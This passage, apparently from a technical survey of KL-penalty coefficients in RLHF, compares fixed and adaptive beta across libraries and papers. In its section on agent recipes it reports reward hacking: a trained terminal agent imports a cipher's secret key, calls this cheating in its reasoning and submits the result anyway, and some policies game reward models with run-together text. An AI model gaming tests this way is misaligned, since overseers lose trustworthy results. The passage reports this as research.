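The RL4LMs paper gives the gain as 0.2, but the library's code uses 0.1. With a gain of 0.1, β could only have moved between 0.036 and 0.27 in the paper's 50-update runs, a much narrower range than the one calculated earlier for 0.2. If the experiments used the code as released, this strengthens the suspicion that β followed much the same path for different targets.

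RL4LMs has functions for saving and restoring β with the rest of a training run. The classes in verl and TorchRL don't, so the surrounding program has to save β. A run that resumes from a checkpoint with the initial β starts with the wrong penalty, because β reflects the errors accumulated before the checkpoint.

### Misleading names and descriptions

TRL 0.11.4 had two settings with similar names. The controller used "target", which defaulted to 6. The other setting, target_kl, defaulted to 1 and controlled early stopping, a separate feature that was off by default. Early stopping measured how much the current PPO update had changed the policy, per token, and skipped the remaining passes over the batch if that change exceeded 1.5 times target_kl. The default limit was therefore 1.5 nats per token. Reaching it would typically mean that the sampled tokens had become about 4.5 times less likely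 within one update, so early stopping would rarely trigger. In verl and RL4LMs, target_kl is the controller's target, so copying its value between TRL and either library can change a different mechanism.

In the source code of the same TRL version, β stays constant when adaptive control is off, although the documentation calls this alternative "linear".

trlX's documentation describes "target" as the "Target value for KL coefficient" and the horizon as the number of steps the coefficient takes to reach it. Under a literal reading, a target of 6 would move β to 6. The description is almost certainly a mistake, because the three settings have the same names as those of OpenAI's controller, where the target is a KL value and the horizon sets only the speed of adjustment.

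A more dangerous error affects anyone who calls TorchRL's controller directly. PyTorch documents the update function's input as the KL between the newest policy and the initial one, but the code treats it as the penalty term, −β times the log-ratio, and divides by −β to recover the KL. If a user follows the documentation and enters a KL of 6 when β is 0.1, the controller calculates a KL of −60 and lowers β. It lowers β for any positive KL, so the penalty keeps weakening no matter how far the policy has drifted. TorchRL's own response generator avoids the problem by passing the penalty term.

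In their walkthrough, Huang and colleagues reprint OpenAI's controller correctly but misdescribe it twice. As noted earlier, they write that KL is measured from the previous policy, but their own section on the per-token penalty takes the log-ratios against the reference policy. They also write that β changes only when KL leaves "a predefined target range", as in the 2017 rule. The 2019 code has no such range, and at a KL of 6.1 nats and a gain of 0.1 it already raises β by about 0.17 per cent.

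## Fixed, adaptive or no penalty: choices and evidence

Ziegler and colleagues used their adaptive controller in only some of their experiments. In the style tasks, it steered the policy to a KL divergence of 6 nats when labellers rewarded vivid description and 10 nats when they rewarded positive sentiment. For summarisation, they fixed β at 0.1 for CNN and Daily Mail news articles and at 0.03 for Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They don't explain the split in their methods section.

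The best-known later projects all used a fixed β. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) did so for summarisation. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used 0.02, according to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used a much smaller value. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta, 2023) used two values, the lower one for the larger models.

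| Project | Control of β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Adaptive | Target of 6 or 10 nats per response |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarisation | Fixed | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Fixed | 0.05 |
| InstructGPT | Fixed | 0.02 |
| Bai and colleagues | Fixed | 0.001 |
| Llama 2 | Fixed | 0.01 (7B and 13B), 0.005 (34B and 70B) |
| RL4LMs, film reviews | Adaptive | Targets of 0.02 to 0.1 nats per token |
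| Huang and colleagues, summarisation | Fixed | 0.05 |

The fixed values span a factor of 100, but they don't show which projects penalised KL most strictly, because the reward models had different scales. Anthropic's penalty was weak relative to its own reward scale. At a KL of 100 nats, it subtracted only 0.1 points from the reward. In a reward model trained on comparisons, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another has a 52.5 per cent chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

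### Comparable runs and unknown reward scales

The 2019 experiments illustrate the original argument for adapting β, which was that runs at equal KL are easier to compare. In the sentiment task, labellers preferred a policy trained with 5,000 human comparisons to one trained with 20,000 in 48 per cent of cases. Both runs had the same KL target, which suggests that the extra data made little difference. The TL;DR runs used a fixed β, and their results are harder to interpret. The policy trained with 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained with 15,000 in 79 per cent of cases, but it beat the one trained with 30,000 in only 40 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues suspected noise, but unequal KL may also have contributed, since nothing held KL constant across those runs.

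Developers can also compare runs at equal KL without a controller by saving checkpoints throughout each run, plotting quality against KL, and comparing the curves. This requires more evaluation, which is expensive when people do the judging, but it gives a curve for each method instead of a single point.

The other main argument for an adaptive controller is reward scale. A new reward model may need a new β, whereas a target in nats means the same thing whatever the reward scale. Normalising the reward is simpler but solves only part of the problem. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward models to a variance of 1 and still chose coefficients that differed by a factor of more than three for their two summarisation tasks. They didn't find one target that suited every experiment either, using 8 nats with the mock sentiment reward as well as the 6 and 10 nats for human judgments.

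### What a fixed coefficient keeps simple

PPO usually trains a value network alongside the policy. At each token, this network predicts how much penalised reward is still to come, and PPO uses the prediction to measure whether a response did better or worse than expected. If β changes, the penalised reward changes too, so the network has to learn new predictions.

The 2019 controller causes only a small disturbance. With β at 0.15 and KL at 6 nats, the penalty on an average response is 0.9. Changing β by 2 per cent changes that penalty by 0.018, which is small compared with the rewards' initial standard deviation of 1. Doubling β adds 0.9 to the penalty, but this takes at least 35 updates, and the network keeps learning during that time. The objection applies more strongly to a fast controller, such as the PID version in Pixelis.

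The objective can change even when β is fixed. In their main summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed but retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, so the value network had to track a changing reward. Many newer recipes, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no value network. GRPO scores each response against other responses to the same prompt, all under the same β.

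Changing β makes training curves harder to read. If β falls from 0.15 to 0.075 at a KL of 6 nats, the penalised reward rises by 0.45 even if the policy stays the same. Anyone using a controller therefore has to look at the raw reward and the KL separately.

A fixed penalty also has fewer settings. It needs only β, while an adaptive penalty needs a starting β, a target KL and a horizon. The starting β matters little in a long training run, and the horizon can often stay at its default if the library counts responses, as OpenAI's code did. The target is the hardest to set, because choosing 6 nats rather than 10 requires some idea of how far the policy can drift before the reward model becomes unreliable. Choosing a fixed β requires much the same knowledge.

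The two methods also respond differently when a policy can gain unusually high reward. A fixed β applies the same penalty to every nat, so a policy that can gain more reward moves further from the reference model. This is sensible if the reward is right. It was wrong in the two runs of Huang and colleagues that reached about 50 and 85 nats, where the policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces and the reward model gave the result high scores. A controller with a target of 10 nats would have kept raising β to counter that drift, but it would also have held back a policy that had found a real improvement at 50 nats.

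### What the experiments measured

No published experiment appears to compare fixed and adaptive β at the same final KL. A simple test would be to train several seeds with a controller, find a fixed β that gives the same average KL, and have people judge both sets of responses. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that adapting β produces a better policy rather than just a more predictable KL.

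In its RL4LMs experiments, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* compared several KL targets for the adaptive controller with no penalty. Without the penalty, the sentiment score was higher, but so was perplexity. The penalty therefore reduced reward but kept the text more natural. The comparison had no fixed-β arm, so it remains open whether a constant β would have balanced reward and naturalness better.

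The same researchers also tested NLPO, an algorithm that restricts the policy more directly. It keeps a periodically updated copy of the policy and allows sampling only from that copy's most likely tokens, the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold. In their sentiment experiments, NLPO with a KL penalty balanced reward and naturalness better than PPO did. This is some evidence that controlling the average KL is not enough on its own, since a few very unlikely tokens can spoil a response without changing the average much.

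Gao and colleagues tested the effect of a KL penalty more directly. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they trained policies against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

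gain = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1, or at a KL of exp(2(a/b − 1)). As an illustration, the peak is at 7.4 nats if a/b is 2 and at 55 nats if a/b is 3. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. If the formula holds elsewhere, the best KL target depends heavily on the quality of the reward model, and a default of 6 nats has no special status.

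At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty's effect to early stopping, since the policy settled at a lower KL. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they left it out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

If this holds in other settings, a fixed β, an adaptive β and early stopping are three ways of choosing a point on the same curve. An adaptive controller lets the developer choose that point directly by setting a target KL, but it doesn't find the curve's peak. Outside a synthetic experiment, finding the peak requires human evaluation at several values of KL.

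### Why reasoning and agent recipes drop the penalty

Lambert describes a return to a small fixed β and then, in many recipes for reasoning models, a move to no penalty. By 2026, dropping the penalty had spread to agents, models that work through a task by running commands or calling other tools. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Without a reference policy, an adaptive controller has no KL divergence to measure.

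A change in the reward is part of the explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, still gives the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF, because a policy may exploit a reward model's errors. Reasoning and coding tasks often use verifiable rewards instead, where a program checks the final answer or runs tests. Such a check doesn't become unreliable merely because the policy writes text that the reference policy would not. The reward's scale is also known in advance, which removes one reason for adapting β.

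Long responses also make the penalty large relative to the reward. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β at 0.05, a KL of 20 nats produces a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, an average drift of only 0.002 nats per token adds up to 20 nats.

Programs that check answers have flaws too. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with β set to 0. They generated about 14,600 tasks and used a stronger language model to inspect them, which flagged 76.4 per cent for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9 per cent for leaking the answer. After repairs, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark rose from 59.8 to 65.6 per cent.

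Even the model trained on repaired tasks sometimes cheated. Asked to break a cipher, it imported the secret key from another module, wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, and submitted the result anyway. A KL penalty is a weak defence against such cheating, whereas better tests address the fault that allows it. Importing a key takes only a few tokens, so it may add very little KL, while the penalty also applies to every useful change in a long solution.

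In long agent runs, errors in the probabilities used for training are a more pressing problem than distance from the starting model. To save time, developers often generate responses on separate machines while training continues, so the copy of the model that generates a response may be several updates old. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps. The generating and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Errors from both sources can build up more over long runs, which in these experiments were limited to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls. Lambert reports that instability in TMax grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

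A penalty on distance from the reference policy does not measure this gap. TMax uses an algorithm called DPPO, which compares a token's probability in the training copy with its probability when it was generated. If the estimated divergence exceeds 0.1, DPPO leaves the token out of the update. It uses the difference between the probabilities because ratios are erratic for rare tokens. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10 but the difference is only 0.0009.

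Runs often collapsed after 300 steps until Ivison and colleagues sampled more responses per prompt, raised the numerical precision of the model's last layer, and made the machines running the tasks more reliable. Machine reliability could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. Lambert, a co-author, reports that they also tried a small KL penalty, which made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. He gives no figures for the trade-off, so it is hard to say how close the decision was.

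These mismatches would also trouble an adaptive controller, because responses written by an older copy of the policy can bias the measured KL.

Without the penalty, the policy does not necessarily drift without limit. In one run that Lambert shows, a 7-billion-parameter model trained at β = 0 for about a million responses. Its KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. Lambert also cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those close to the original model. They also found that the loss of old abilities closely tracked KL (R² = 0.96).

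That second finding is a reason to monitor KL even when the reward is perfect. It is less clear whether a penalty is the right response. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse on some public language benchmarks, and raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, did not fully reverse the decline. Mixing in some of the original pretraining objective worked better. In TMax, training without a penalty improved performance outside the terminal tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model went from 72.2 to 93.3 per cent on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model could still use a terminal on those problems, so the gain may not extend to unrelated abilities such as conversation.

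### Direct-OPD adapts the coefficient without a KL target

Adaptive coefficients have not disappeared. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used one for a reward whose scale they could not know. Their method, Direct-OPD, first trains a small model, the teacher, by reinforcement learning. It then rewards a larger model, the student, for choosing tokens that this training made more likely in the teacher:

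reward = log π_after − log π_before

Here π_before and π_after are the teacher before and after its training. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point. With one of these teachers, a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved its AIME 2024 score from 48.3 to 58.3 per cent in about four hours on eight GPUs.

If the teacher had reached the optimum for some reward r and KL coefficient β, its log-ratio would equal r/β plus a constant for each prompt. Feng and colleagues point out that neither r nor β can be recovered from the two versions of the teacher, so the right coefficient for the student cannot be calculated in advance. They also trained some teachers with a KL coefficient of 0, for which r/β has no finite value. The log-ratio can still serve as a reward, but its scale then depends partly on how long and how hard the teacher was trained.

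Their controller uses only the sign of the average reward in a batch. It raises the student's KL coefficient by 1 per cent if the average is positive and lowers it by 1 per cent if it is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. Crossing that range takes about 162 updates, a little over half of a 300-step run.

A short calculation makes the rule easier to interpret. Averaged over the student's own responses, the reward is

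KL(π, π_before) − KL(π, π_after)

where π is the student. A positive average means that the student is closer to the trained teacher than to the untrained one. The controller then strengthens the pull towards the student's starting point, and it comes to rest when the two distances are equal. (The code uses only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, so this is approximate.) It therefore does have a target, though not one in nats from the reference policy.

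Feng and colleagues argue that equal distances are a good place to stop because a large average reward can mean that the student has drifted into text to which both versions of the teacher assign low probability, where the difference between them carries little information. Their tests with several fixed coefficients give this some support, since a higher average reward sometimes went with worse accuracy. The best fixed value also varied between teacher–student pairs, and the settings they list range from 0.8 to 2.

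Response length also mattered. With the coefficient fixed at 1, the 1.7-billion-parameter student trained for 40 steps on responses of up to either 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. The longer limit moved the student further towards the trained teacher but lowered its average AIME score from 48.8 to 45.6.

The sensitivity tests are good evidence against reusing one coefficient everywhere, but weaker evidence for this particular controller. Feng and colleagues plot the adaptive runs alongside the fixed ones without matching their KL, so a good adaptive result could come from adjusting the coefficient during training or from ending up near a good value. The limits on the coefficient also bring back some of the dependence on scale that the sign rule avoids. If a teacher's log-ratios were ten times larger, the student would need a coefficient about ten times larger for the same balance, which would probably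 exceed the upper limit of 2.5.
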